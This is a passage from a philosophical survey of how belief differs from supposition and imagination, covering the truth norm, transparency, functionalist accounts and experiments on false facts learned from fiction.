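Shah and Velleman's discussion of hypotheses helps clarify what applying a norm might involve. Someone adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. She accepts that as the sum but says she won't believe it until she has checked. Shah and Velleman say that she is classifying her acceptance as a hypothesis, which she may hold even if it turns out to be false, provided she is really testing it. If she stops checking, she loses that permission and has to treat the acceptance as a belief. In this limited sense she can decide what to believe, though she can't decide to believe that the sum is 3 just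 because she likes the number.

Practical considerations can affect how a person classifies her acceptance of a proposition. If she already thinks there is a predator in the shadows, she has good reason to treat the thought as a belief and stop testing it. If she thinks she has proved Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, she has good reason to keep checking. Shah and Velleman do not count these cases as exceptions to transparency, because in both she already accepts the proposition and is choosing how to classify that acceptance.

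Other people can dispute how a person classifies his own attitude. If a man says he is merely assuming the worst about his medical tests to be prepared, but shows no interest in getting the results, his friends may suspect that he really believes the news will be bad. Conversely, a man who says he believes his cough is harmless, but keeps taking his temperature and reading about lung cancer, seems to be treating that as a hypothesis.

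The planner's supposition is not a hypothesis in this sense, because she isn't testing whether the bridge is closed.

If part of the concept of belief describes no fact, it may be unclear what psychologists study when they study beliefs. Shah and Velleman reply that believing is "a property and more". The property is truth-regulated acceptance, and they suspect that psychologists study this property, since the norm matters little for explaining behaviour.

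*Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* notes that Shah later gave up expressivism and came to think there are facts about correctness. According to the handout, it is also unclear whether, on Shah and Velleman's joint account, a state could be an acceptance regulated for truth and still not be a belief. The philosopher's view of his colleague is the natural candidate for such a state, but they explicitly decline to say that it is not a belief. They do not identify any further psychological ingredient that would make it a belief.

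### Whether a norm is strong enough

Many people accept norms that they don't follow. Wald imagines someone who thinks lying is wrong but whose friend has just had a terrible haircut. He may lie to spare his friend's feelings. Even if he thinks that nothing could ever justify lying, he may still lie out of weakness of will. But weakness of will can't make the driver consciously believe that the bridge is open just because that would be convenient. Wald concludes that neither an ordinary norm nor even a decisive one could explain why transparency is so strict.

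Shah and Velleman can reply that this objection compares deciding with merely accepting a norm. On their view, deliberating already involves trying to reach a correct result, so someone who tried to believe what was convenient would no longer be deliberating about what to believe. But then the aim of deliberation explains much of transparency.

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms to keep up standards of belief*, raise a related problem about what the norm requires. It can't require people to believe everything true, since nobody has a duty to believe all the truths about the number of blades of grass on every private lawn in London. Shah and Velleman accept this point and treat the norm as forbidding false beliefs and merely permitting true ones.

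A norm that merely permits true beliefs doesn't settle whether to form them. Sullivan-Bissett imagines that, while trying to finish a paper, she finds good evidence that her partner is unfaithful and concludes that he is. She would rather not believe it, and if the truth norm merely permits the belief, she should be able to decline. But she can't reach this conclusion and leave open whether to believe it. The norm explains why false beliefs are excluded, but not why settling whether something is true also settles whether to believe it.

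Shah and Velleman answer that someone deliberating about whether to believe that p is committed to forming the belief if it would be correct, a commitment that the permission alone doesn't supply. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof respond that the norm then no longer explains transparency by itself. If deliberators are committed only to forming *some* belief, they could still reject a true one because it was painful. If deliberation by its nature excludes every consideration except truth, that explains transparency without the norm.

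A defender of the norm might say instead that withholding belief is also an attitude, one that is incorrect once a person has established that p. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof draw on Jane Friedman's work to argue that people can withhold belief for reasons other than lack of evidence. For example, someone may think it morally corrupt to have any opinions about Middle East politics. She still has to choose between believing and withholding, even if the truth norm permits her to believe.

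Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss also object that nobody can use the truth norm as a guide. To find out whether the norm permits her to believe that the bridge is closed, the driver must first find out whether it is closed, and by then she already believes it. Shah and Velleman allow that she can't aim at truth directly. On their account, she follows methods she regards as reliable, such as checking the traffic map, and the norm guides her by leading her to ask whether the bridge is closed. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reply that a mere permission would not make her interested only in the truth.

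They think that a standard need not involve any "ought". One can judge that a spanner meets the guidelines for a well-made spanner, or that a car breaks the parking regulations, without thinking that anyone ought to have done anything differently. A true belief meets the standard for beliefs in the same sense. If it is just a psychological fact that people endorse that standard when they deliberate, transparency follows without a norm.

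This criticism succeeds against the claim that a permissive norm alone explains transparency. It is weaker against an account that combines the norm with the aim of deliberation, as Shah and Velleman's does. Defenders of the combined account still have to show that the norm explains something the aim doesn't.

### The aim of the person who deliberates

Steglich-Petersen originally answered the teleologist's dilemma in 2006 by distinguishing how beliefs in general are regulated from what a person aims to do when she deliberates. Her cognitive systems may regulate her beliefs only weakly. But when she asks whether to believe that p, she aims to believe it only if it is true, and as far as she is aware, only this aim guides her. Her wishes can still influence the outcome without her knowledge. He also argued that following a norm could not explain something that people do without exception.

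Sullivan-Bissett objects with a dilemma based on Owens's point that people can weigh their aims against one another, even the aim of staying alive. If nobody can weigh the aim of belief against other aims, it isn't an aim. If people can, Sullivan-Bissett could weigh the truth about her partner against her peace of mind, and deliberation would not be transparent.

Steglich-Petersen replies that people weigh the aim of truth against their other aims when they decide whether to form a belief about a matter at all. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof, in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*, answer that whether to form a belief about a matter is a different question from whether to believe that p, and that someone who decides against forming a belief has not yet adopted the aim of truth.

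The comparison with other activities partly supports Steglich-Petersen. A woman doing a crossword may stop because dinner is ready, but her hunger is irrelevant to the answer to seven across. She can also write in a word she knows is wrong, just to fill the grid, but then she is no longer trying to solve the puzzle. Likewise, someone who stopped caring whether p was true would no longer be trying to find out whether p. So an aim can make other considerations irrelevant within an activity, even though they affect whether a person takes part in it.

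In his 2013 paper, Steglich-Petersen goes further and argues that the concept of belief plays no part in transparency. When a person asks whether p is true, without thinking about belief, she can also consciously settle the question only by what she takes to be relevant to p's truth. The two restrictions are so alike that they probably have the same explanation. That explanation can't be that she is applying the concept of belief, because she doesn't use it in asking whether p is true.

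He derives the restriction from the general principle that nobody can do something with a certain aim while aware that doing it will not further that aim. If a man says that he rolls over in bed twice every morning to improve his health, but also says he knows that it does nothing for his health, he must be mistaken or insincere about one of these claims. Similarly, a person who is trying to find out whether p can't knowingly rely on something irrelevant to p, because that won't help her find out.

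Steglich-Petersen extends this explanation to the question whether to believe that p by arguing that people often use those words just to ask whether p is true. For example, Bob consults two weather services about the Costa Brava, and one reports sun while the other reports cloud. When he says "Now I wonder what to believe!", he wants to know what the weather is like. On another occasion, Bob wonders whether it might be good for him to believe in an afterlife despite the lack of evidence. This time he is asking about belief, and his question does not immediately give way to the question whether there is an afterlife.

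Shah and Velleman use a different example, in which the president asserts that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction. They say a listener naturally asks "Should I believe that?" before asking whether it is true. Steglich-Petersen replies that the listener is asking either whether the claim is true or whether to trust the president. His proposal fits many ordinary uses of "what to believe", but it is harder to show that people who use the concept of belief in earnest never move straight to the question of truth.

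Shah and Velleman's own account of judgment is close to his explanation. They think nobody can judge at will because the act of judging already aims to affirm only what is true. If this aim already restricts what a person can consider, the truth norm may not be needed to explain transparency. One could still have other reasons for thinking that false beliefs are incorrect.

### Transparency as the product of a biological function

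Sullivan-Bissett thinks that neither aims nor norms can explain transparency, because both explanations make it depend on something the believer does. In her view, people are largely passive in forming beliefs this way. They find themselves unable to believe a proposition on any basis other than whether it is true, and she explains this by the evolutionary history of the mechanisms that produce their beliefs.

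She adopts a version of the motivational view, on which a state is a belief because of how it combines with desires to produce action. She adds that the mechanisms that produce human beliefs have the biological function of producing true ones, because ancestors with true beliefs generally acted more successfully. This function resembles that of the mechanisms that change a chameleon's skin, which is to produce whatever pattern matches the animal's current surroundings.

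According to Sullivan-Bissett, natural selection favoured neural structures that make people turn from the question whether to believe that p to the question whether p. A person can deliberate this way without thinking that true beliefs are useful. Their usefulness explains why she has these structures, but it isn't her reason for attending to the truth.

On this account, transparency is a contingent fact about creatures with a certain history. Wald gives a reason to think it is necessary. If a being's deliberation weren't transparent, it could consciously form beliefs on grounds it knew had nothing to do with their truth, and most philosophers consider this impossible. Sullivan-Bissett answers that the claim of necessity comes from theories that make truth part of the concept of belief, and that anyone who defines belief by its motivational role has no reason to accept the claim.

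Sullivan-Bissett leaves biological function out of the definition of belief because of a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact replica of a living person. The replica has no evolutionary history, so its mechanisms have no biological function. But it talks, runs and worries about its partner's fidelity just as the original would, and she thinks it has beliefs. Her account therefore avoids the objection to Velleman based on Rosen's fifteen-year-old world.

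The weakest part of her explanation is the step from function to transparency. Selection for true beliefs would explain why people care a good deal about evidence. But she also thinks that evolution gave the same mechanisms a second function, producing some beliefs that are useful whether or not they are true. She needs to explain why people never openly consider this usefulness when they deliberate. In appealing to neural structures, she claims that something prevents them from doing so but doesn't explain how. Her account also gives up using transparency to define the difference between belief and supposition, and it depends on a difference in motivational role that Velleman denies.

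### Belief as a commitment

For Shah and Velleman, the truth norm belongs to the concept of belief. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, argues that it comes from the act of believing. On this view, to believe that p is to represent p as true and thereby subject that representation to the standard of being correct if and only if p is true. Singh compares this to a personal commitment, such as Jacky's to Joan, which makes Jacky answerable for how she treats Joan in a way that she was not before.

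Someone who believes that p is committed to her belief being correct only if p is true, and she can't also make its correctness depend on how useful it is. A lawyer who takes his client's innocence for granted in court has made no such commitment, so he hasn't failed by any standard of his own if the client is guilty. The same is true of a mathematician who assumes something false to prove a theorem. Singh says that if any standard applies to her assumption, it is whether the assumption helps with the proof.

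Singh thinks this explains transparency better than a norm in the concept of belief does. If someone consciously flouted a norm in the concept, it would follow at most that she didn't understand the concept, not that she hadn't formed a belief. But if believing consists in holding oneself to the standard of truth, a person can't believe that p while basing her representation of p on considerations she regards as wholly irrelevant to whether p is true. She can still fall short of that standard through wishful thinking, as people fall short of other commitments.

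A drawback of this view is that it makes belief voluntary. Singh replies that what is voluntary need not be arbitrary. Sincere assertion is voluntary, yet nobody can sincerely assert something without regard to whether she takes it to be true. The reply is fair for considered judgments, but less convincing when the driver sees barriers across the road and immediately believes they are there.

Shah and Velleman had already raised a difficulty for earlier descriptions of belief as a commitment to truth. If the commitment consists in accepting a norm, toddlers and animals can't have beliefs, because they lack the necessary concepts. Holding one's own representations to a standard seems to require at least as much sophistication as accepting a norm. Putting the norm in the concept of belief avoids this problem, since a child can then have a belief without being able to think of it as one.

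### What an experiment could detect

These disagreements limit what an experiment on belief could establish. An experimenter can change the evidence and see whether a subject stops accepting a proposition, offer a reward for accepting it, or check whether the subject keeps looking for evidence against it. These tests measure only how the subject's acceptance is regulated. Two observers could agree about the results for the philosopher and his adversary and still disagree about whether to hold the philosopher's attitude to the standard of truth. On the expressivist reading, they could disagree about this even if neither had missed a fact.

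Transparency doesn't settle which account of belief is correct. A subject who deliberates aloud and mentions only evidence may be applying a truth norm, pursuing an aim or doing what natural selection has equipped her to do. She would say the same thing on all three accounts. An animal that can't ask itself what to believe has no deliberation for us to observe.

Regulation itself is easier to test, but the weak version makes it a matter of degree. The nervous passenger goes on believing that the plane will crash after she has concluded that it won't. If an experimenter took any resistance to evidence as proof that an attitude was only a supposition or a fantasy, they would have to say that she doesn't believe the plane will crash.

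## Accounts that separate belief from supposition by what each does

Beliefs affect what people do, feel and infer in ways that suppositions don't. A driver who believes that a bridge is closed takes the tunnel, worries about being late and tells her passenger why, while a planner who only supposes that it is closed does none of this. Functionalists about belief think that such differences are enough to tell the two attitudes apart without appealing to an aim or norm. They hold that a state is a belief if it has the functional role of a belief, meaning a belief's pattern of causes and effects.

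In *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination* (2013), Sinhababu defends this view by attacking what he calls the norm-application theory, according to which a representation is a belief only if the person has a further attitude that holds it to the standard of truth. John Urmson proposed in 1967 that someone is remembering an event rather than imagining it if she intends her account to succeed only by matching what happened. Lloyd Humberstone requires a similar background intention for belief in general, and for Shah and Velleman the further attitude is acceptance of the truth norm. Sinhababu agrees that beliefs ought to be true but denies that holding a representation to that standard makes it a belief.

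### Applying the truth norm to an imagining

Sinhababu describes a case in which he decides that it is unjust to imagine that someone loves him when she doesn't, and so applies the truth norm to his imaginings. If he knows that a woman loves him, he can imagine that she does without breaking his rule. He then has a belief and an imagining with the same content, and the rule doesn't turn the imagining into a second belief. This combination is ordinary, as when someone away at a conference imagines returning to the office and knows that she will.

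The man might instead know that the woman doesn't love him, but get carried away and imagine that she does. He would only be breaking his own rule, yet if applying the truth norm were sufficient for belief, he would believe that she loves him. Sinhababu's later survey, *Imagination and Belief*, adds that the man might feel guilty about the fantasy, which would make no sense if he believed it.

In a similar example about supposition, Vera vows, for the sake of truth, never even to assume anything false. One day she gets carried away and constructs a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a claim by assuming it and deriving an absurdity. She has violated her norm by assuming the position she was trying to refute, but she hasn't believed it, even briefly.

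A defender might say that the person must follow the truth norm and not merely apply it. This doesn't help with the man who imagines only the love he really has, because he does follow the norm. If following the norm were also necessary for belief, there could be no false beliefs. Sinhababu also points out that a requirement to follow the norm is a requirement on how the representation arises, persists and disappears, which are facts his functionalist opponents would appeal to anyway.

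Shah and Velleman require both that a person apply the norm and that evidence regulate the acceptance. Evidence doesn't regulate the runaway fantasy or Vera's assumption, so these two cases count mainly against Urmson. The man who obeys his rule is a harder case for Shah and Velleman, because he applies the norm and keeps his imagining in line with the truth. They could answer, as with the pupil who imagines Waterloo accurately, that his imagining follows the truth only through his beliefs. But that answer concerns how evidence reaches the imagining and makes no use of the norm.

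### Believing without the truth norm

Sinhababu's other two characters seem to have beliefs without applying the norm of truth. Priscilla, a pragmatist, is convinced that truth doesn't matter to what she ought to believe, and thinks she should have whatever representations are most useful. Oliver has read a sensational article claiming that positive thinking reduces the risk of cancer, so he replaces the norm of truth with a norm of optimism. If applying the norm of truth were necessary for belief, Priscilla would have no beliefs, and Oliver would have lost all of his by taking the article's advice.

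The best reply Sinhababu can find is that Priscilla and Oliver perhaps still accept the norm of truth, whatever they say, because they will form gloomy beliefs when faced with powerful and depressing evidence. He objects that this infers a person's norms from how her beliefs form. By the same reasoning, a wishful thinker would accept a norm that permits wishful thinking, and we could no longer say that he falls short of his own standard. The defender could answer that a person's norms show in her general habits, not her lapses. But a functionalist can appeal to those habits directly, without mentioning a norm.

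Shah and Velleman can also reply that they require only that whoever classifies an attitude as a belief apply the norm to it. Priscilla's friends can hold her attitudes to the standard of truth even if she won't, just as parents can with a toddler's. Sinhababu anticipates this reply. He notes that Shah and Velleman also want people to defer to one another about what they believe and what they merely treat as a hypothesis, and he takes this to make the believer's own norm decisive. But Priscilla would presumably say that she believes things, and anyone who deferred to her would agree. Her case is therefore a clear counterexample to Humberstone's view, but it is doubtful that it is one to Shah and Velleman's.

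### Differences in inference, perception, action and feeling

Sinhababu's own account starts from four properties that philosophers commonly ascribe to belief. The first is that beliefs combine in inference. A person who believes that p, and that if p then q, will typically come to believe that q if she thinks about it. Imaginings combine similarly with one another, but not so readily with beliefs. In Sinhababu's example, he imagines that his house is on fire and that he is an indestructible superhero, while believing that he is an ordinary mortal whom fire would endanger. The imagined fire and the believed vulnerability together imply that he is in danger, but he doesn't draw that conclusion either in belief or within the story.

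This contrast is less sharp for supposition, because a person can reason from suppositions and beliefs together. The planner supposes that the bridge is closed, adds what she believes about the other roads, and works out that the ring road will be jammed. But she draws this conclusion only under the supposition, and doesn't come to believe that the ring road will be jammed tonight.

Perception also affects belief and imagination differently. Someone reading *Macbeth* sees words on a page and believes that she is holding a book, while she imagines three witches round a cauldron. Belief and imagination also affect speech differently. If someone asks Sinhababu whether he and a platonic friend are dating, the question may make him imagine that they are, but he will say no.

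The remaining property is the connection with action. Velleman, who thinks that belief and imagining motivate people in the same way, says that contrary beliefs usually accompany imaginings and block their effects. Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, reply that this is no accident. A child who knows that a chair is a chair can imagine that it is a pail of water, but she can't normally believe that it is. Imaginings, unlike beliefs, therefore commonly coexist with contrary beliefs, which is why a person who imagines being an eagle and would like to fly doesn't jump off a cliff.

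Feelings distinguish belief from supposition less clearly. Imagining something can cause real fear, and in one experiment men's heart rates rose markedly when they imagined a partner's infidelity. But people watching the nuclear comedy *Dr. Strangelove* can laugh as they imagine the destruction of the world, though they would be horrified if they believed it was happening. José Zalabardo has suggested that belief, unlike assumption, disposes a person to feel convinced. Glüer and Wikforss accept that it may often do so but doubt that this is essential to belief, since a creature could have beliefs without that feeling.

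Sinhababu allows that the truth norm might explain one of these differences, why people assert what they believe. But it can't explain why beliefs combine with beliefs and not with imaginings, because beliefs also combine with desires, to which no truth norm applies. It also doesn't explain perception's influence on belief. Priscilla forms perceptual beliefs like anyone else, and a fantasy can ignore what a person sees even if she forbids herself false fantasies.

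Supposition needs no separate treatment on this account. In one sense, to assume something is just to believe it, as when a traveller assumes that her plane will be on time. In another sense, Sinhababu thinks, assuming is imagining something in order to find out what follows from it, how to defend it or how to prepare for it. A chess player may assume that her erratic opponent will make the best moves, though she expects blunders. When people assume a contradiction to see what follows, Sinhababu suggests, they usually imagine only that the contradictory sentence is true, without trying to imagine the situation it describes. His proposal keeps part of Velleman's approach by using purpose to distinguish supposing from other imagining, but it uses functional role to distinguish both from belief.

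### The belief box and the possible-worlds box

Psychologists and philosophers often describe functional differences with diagrams of boxes and arrows. Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, start with a belief box and a desire box. To believe that Socrates was an Athenian is to have a representation with that content in the belief box. They add a possible-worlds box for representations of what the world would be like if some assumption were true, whether or not the person believes it or wants it to be true. They think people probably use this box for hypothetical reasoning and planning as well as pretence, so the planner's supposition would go there.

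The model has to explain behaviour like that in the psychologist Alan Leslie's tea-party experiment. Two-year-olds pretend to fill two cups with tea. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it and puts it back. When he asks which cup is empty, the children point to the one he turned over, although both have been empty throughout.

On Nichols and Stich's account, the premise that there is a tea party goes into the possible-worlds box. The child's beliefs go in too, except that an "UpDater", the same mechanism that revises her beliefs when she learns something new, removes or alters those that conflict with the premise. She then uses her ordinary inference mechanism to infer that the overturned cup is empty. Another mechanism, the "Script Elaborator", adds details that nothing in the story implies. In Nichols and Stich's informal study of ten college students, a student playing a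 waiter brought a diner a sword to cut his lamb chops and then pretended to behead another diner with it.

Nichols and Stich suggest that the representations in both boxes are in the same code, so a mechanism that works on both will treat them alike. A student playing a cashier took $20 in play money for an order costing $4.85 and correctly gave $15.15 in change. The boxes differ in how representations get into them and in which other processes use them. Perception produces beliefs directly, and the system that decides what to do draws on beliefs and desires. A pretence affects action only through the beliefs it produces. One student pretending to hear a burglar picked up a real telephone and dialled 911, but made sure the call didn't go through.

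The shared mechanisms may not work identically in both boxes. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment by Ziva Kunda in which heavy caffeine users were much less likely than light users to believe evidence that caffeine was harmful. They suggest that such motives might interfere less when the same mechanism works on the possible-worlds box. If so, people would sometimes reason more fairly within a supposition than about what they believe. Velleman can allow this without treating biased reasoning as a sign of mere supposition, because he counts a biased belief as a belief if the mechanisms that regulate it were designed to track the truth, even when something prevents them from doing so.

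Saying that states are in one box means that they share an important cluster of causal properties that other states lack. They needn't be in the same part of the brain, and they may differ from one another in systematic ways. Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, note that Leslie puts pretend representations in quotation marks instead of a box, and regard this as a different notation for the same idea. The box model would therefore still hold if the same brain cells were active in believing and imagining that a bridge is closed, as long as something else made the two states behave differently. The same would be true of a language model that used one internal slot for both.

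Peter Langland-Hassan doubts that pretence requires a separate attitude. He thinks a child at a teddy bears' tea party needs only beliefs about how to act in the game and a desire to act that way. Sinhababu replies that this account explains pretend behaviour better than it explains daydreams or the enjoyment of novels, which involve much less behaviour. Chasid similarly argues in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* that spontaneous imaginings and responses to fiction function differently from beliefs and so can't be a special kind of belief.

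### Acting on a supposition

Unlike Nichols and Stich, Van Leeuwen thinks that imaginings can guide action directly. He distinguishes belief by a further role, that of being the practical ground of the other attitudes. Belief is the practical ground of supposition, for example, if three conditions hold:

1. Beliefs can guide action in every practical setting, whereas suppositions guide it only in certain settings.
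2. Beliefs represent which setting the person is in.
3. When a person chooses to act on a supposition, she makes that choice on the basis of her beliefs.

Van Leeuwen's main example is a game from his childhood. He and his friend Chris were fighting imaginary monsters with sticks for swords when Chris called out from a field of mud that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magical powers. "No, I'm really stuck," said Chris, and Van Leeuwen forgot the monsters and went to pull him out. His imaginings had guided him only while he believed everything was part of the game. But his beliefs were active even during the game, since he suggested magic partly because he didn't want to walk into real mud. The boys resumed play once they believed Chris was free, and merely imagining it would not have been enough.

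He also argues for the second condition. Suppose a person merely imagined that she was playing a game. That imagining could guide her only in the right setting, so she would need another attitude to represent that setting. If that attitude also worked only in the right setting, she would need a third, and so on. The series has to end with an attitude that can guide her in any setting, and belief is the obvious candidate.

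This fits the planner well. She sends imaginary lorries round the ring road while she believes she is doing the exercise, and then drives home over the bridge. Van Leeuwen thinks there could be a separate attitude for every kind of practical setting. A liar even needs a new one for each lie, while he uses his beliefs to keep track of what he has told to whom. Van Leeuwen dislikes talk of boxes because it suggests the mind has a fixed stock of attitudes.

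The account works less well for people who act on a fantasy outside a game. In Velleman's example, a man speaks aloud to his imagined boss, but he doesn't seem to believe he is playing or to choose to act on what he imagines. Van Leeuwen says such choices can be automatic and imaginings may guide action in settings other than play. But unless he can say what those settings are, "setting" could mean any circumstances in which someone acts on an imagining.

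Van Leeuwen himself raises a difficult case. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder felt she had to say prayers in sequences of five to protect her family from car accidents and other disasters. She said she knew the disasters wouldn't happen, but she still felt compelled to act on the thought. Van Leeuwen suspects that her obsessive thoughts had some of the functions of belief but not its full role as practical ground, and he leaves the question to empirical research.

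### States between belief and imagination

If belief consists of several functions, a state might have only some of them. In *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, Schellenberg (2013) argues that belief and imagination lie on a continuum. Her evidence is immersion, in which children at play or method actors lose themselves in a fiction. She thinks someone immersed in imagining that she is a talented wizard may begin to take this to be true. As the state loses functions typical of imagining and gains functions typical of belief, it becomes intermediate between the two. Schellenberg therefore prefers a single box for both attitudes, with pure belief at one end and pure imagination at the other.

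In *The Imagination Box*, Liao and Doggett (2014) describe a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers. At first she is bored and believes that she is a mother pretending to be a cop, but by the end she is completely absorbed and imagines that she is a cop. Both her attitude and the content of her thought have changed, so a continuum of attitudes can't by itself explain the smooth transition. She never even partly believes that she is a cop, since, as Sinhababu remarks, she is unlikely to call the police department to ask why it hasn't paid her.

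Experimental evidence also suggests that immersed people keep track of reality. Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten had an adult bite into a Playdough cookie during a pretend picnic with three- and four-year-olds. The children were engrossed in the game, but the bite shocked them. If they had half believed that the cookie was real, the bite should have surprised them less. Liao and Doggett suspect that a child becomes immersed when she stops attending to the fact that she is pretending, though she still knows it.

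This undermines Schellenberg's use of immersion but doesn't show that intermediate states are impossible. Andy Egan, for instance, has argued that delusions lie between belief and imagination. Liao and Doggett accept that borderline cases are common but deny that they justify merging the boxes. Positing a box makes a claim about the characteristic causes and effects of an attitude. If every borderline case removed a boundary, only one or two boxes would be left for the whole mind, and they would explain nothing.

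### How far functionalists and Velleman disagree

Velleman's best reply is that a state's functional role includes its causes as well as its effects. Nichols and Stich distinguish beliefs from desires partly by their causes, and Sinhababu's list includes the effect of perception on belief. Being formed, kept and dropped in response to evidence is then a functional property. On this reading, functionalists have mostly added to Velleman's account rather than refuted it.

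Glüer and Wikforss define belief by this whole role, including its sensitivity to evidence and its effects on action and further belief. They point out that Velleman himself describes beliefs as "reality-tested" cognitions, which people are disposed to revise or discard if they aren't true. This describes what beliefs do without mentioning what anything was designed for. If that is all he needs, he and the functionalists may differ mainly in emphasis. He stresses what forms and removes beliefs, while they also count the effects of beliefs.

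But Velleman asks for more, namely mechanisms designed to track the truth. Davidson's swamp replica responds to evidence and acts on the results, yet nothing designed its mind. Functionalists can say that it has beliefs. Glüer and Wikforss also describe the reverse case, a "wild man" whose thoughts have no logical or evidential connection with one another and make no sense of his actions. If his mechanisms were designed for truth and have broken down, Velleman may have to call the thoughts beliefs, since a heart that has stopped working is still a heart. The functionalist verdict is more plausible in both cases. Velleman could adopt it by dropping the design requirement and asking only how the state actually responds to evidence.

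The accounts would still disagree about states that have the typical effects of belief but not its typical causes, or the reverse. For example, a nervous passenger might be so convinced her plane will crash that she warns her family and makes her will, though no evidence could weaken her conviction. Her conviction is a belief if judged by its effects, but not if judged by its regulation, unless something designed to track the truth is failing to do so. The opposite case would be an imagining that changed whenever the evidence changed but guided action only in a game. Definitions that use the whole functional role can't settle either case without weighing the parts of that role against each other. Liao and Doggett say that a state needs only "enough" of belief's characteristic functions, which leaves open whether responding to evidence matters more than guiding action.

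## Beliefs that resist evidence and imaginings that follow it

Some beliefs hardly respond to evidence, while some imaginings and suppositions respond to it quickly. Readers come to believe false claims from novels they know are fiction, and psychiatric patients hold on to delusions that everyone around them can refute. Yet a planner who supposes that a bridge will be closed on Monday may change her supposition as soon as the council moves the roadworks to Tuesday. If responding to evidence is what makes an acceptance a belief, the delusion might be an imagining and the planner's supposition might be a belief.

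### False facts from stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, studied what people learn about the real world from short stories. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, asked whether readers can protect themselves against errors in stories. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017), in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, describe the first of Marsh and Fazio's three experiments. Participants read four stories that each referred to eight facts. Four of the facts were well known (70% of people in an earlier survey had answered questions about them correctly) and four were obscure (15%). The stories stated half of the facts correctly and replaced the rest with plausible errors. In one story, a character shows off the main tool for navigating by the stars, which is a sextant in the correct version and a compass in the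 misleading one. Participants then took a 96-question general knowledge test and were told not to guess.

Some participants were warned, before or after reading, that fiction writers take liberties with facts and that some of the information might be wrong. These participants made fewer mistakes on the test overall but repeated no fewer errors from the stories. In the second experiment, simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting errors, did not help either. In the third experiment, participants pressed a key whenever they noticed an error, and they then repeated fewer of the errors. According to Dreyer (2013), they still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed.

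Neither ignorance nor forgetting the source of the information fully explains these results. *More than true or false* describes a study in which Fazio and colleagues tested people's knowledge two weeks before giving them the misleading stories, and presents it as an example of how readers acquire misconceptions even about simple facts. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that only the older children repeated the stories' errors, although they remembered the source better than the younger ones did. Children of all ages also answered more questions correctly after hearing the right answer in a story, so relying on stories is often useful.

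But a wrong answer on a test is weak evidence of belief. "Compass" may just be the first word that comes to mind when a participant reads a question about navigation. The instruction not to guess makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an answer that comes easily can feel like knowledge.

Other experiments asked participants directly for their opinions. In a study from 2000 that Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti discuss, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read about a girl whom an escaped psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. They labelled the text a short story for some readers and a newspaper report for others. Afterwards, readers rated statements such as "malls are not safe places" and reported how absorbed they had been ("transportation"). Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with statements that fitted the story. The label made no difference,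 even among readers who remembered it correctly. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, similarly found no difference in reading behaviour among 1,742 people when stories were labelled as based on true or fictional events.

To check whether people who already feared malls found the story more absorbing, Green and Brock asked fifty participants for their opinions five to nine weeks before the reading. These opinions did not predict absorption. But this doesn't show that absorption changed anyone's mind, since suggestible people may be both easier to absorb and easier to persuade. Green later tried to vary absorption by telling some readers to relax and others to think critically, but the instructions had no effect on how absorbed they were, so the evidence that absorption causes the change is still only correlational.

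### The argument against even weak regulation

Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti use these findings against Steglich-Petersen, who answers the teleologist's dilemma by saying that all beliefs are at least weakly regulated for truth. They argue that no single level of regulation is common to all beliefs. A reader who knows that the murder is invented has gained no evidence about malls, so evidence can't explain why she now thinks they are dangerous. Her belief is less well regulated than one she might reach by careful deliberation, and a teleologist who lowers the standard far enough to include it faces the dilemma again.

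One reply is to deny that the readers acquire beliefs. Anna Ichino and Gregory Currie point out that in other similar experiments people returned to their earlier attitudes within days or even hours, which suggests a passing mood. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that people can form a belief and give it up in a single conversation. They cite studies of dating couples in which the experimenter's style of questioning changed what people said about the future of their relationship. Those opinions didn't last either, but the participants could have held them sincerely and then changed their minds. Steglich-Petersen thinks such instability supports his view, because regulation can operate after a belief has formed. But it supports his view only if the readers drop their new opinions because of the evidence and not because they forget the story.

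He could also say that readers treat the story as the author's testimony about the world. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti answer that this would not justify the readers' beliefs, at least in Marsh and Fazio's experiment, where the warning told them that the author might be unreliable. But a belief can respond to evidence without being justified. Someone who trusts a bad witness is still responding to what the witness says, and would usually stop believing it if a better witness contradicted it.

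The experiments show that regulation varies in strength and can be very weak while someone is reading, but they don't show that it is ever absent. No experiment found that participants still answered "compass" after reading an encyclopedia entry about sextants. The third experiment suggests that readers can check what they read but usually don't. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites several earlier studies in which checking reduced the uptake of misinformation.

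Corrections are a more direct test, because they supply evidence against something a person has already accepted. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that retracted information often still influences people's reasoning, even when they remember the retraction well. A detailed warning about this effect reduced it more than a general reminder that the media don't always check their facts, but did not eliminate it. The people in the study responded to the evidence they had, but not as much as they should have.

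### Believing before assessing

Weak regulation by evidence would be normal if, as the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed, people believe whatever they understand. On his view, which he traces to Spinoza, rejecting a false claim is a second step that takes effort, so anything that interrupts this step leaves the belief in place. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti suggest that absorption in a story might interrupt it.

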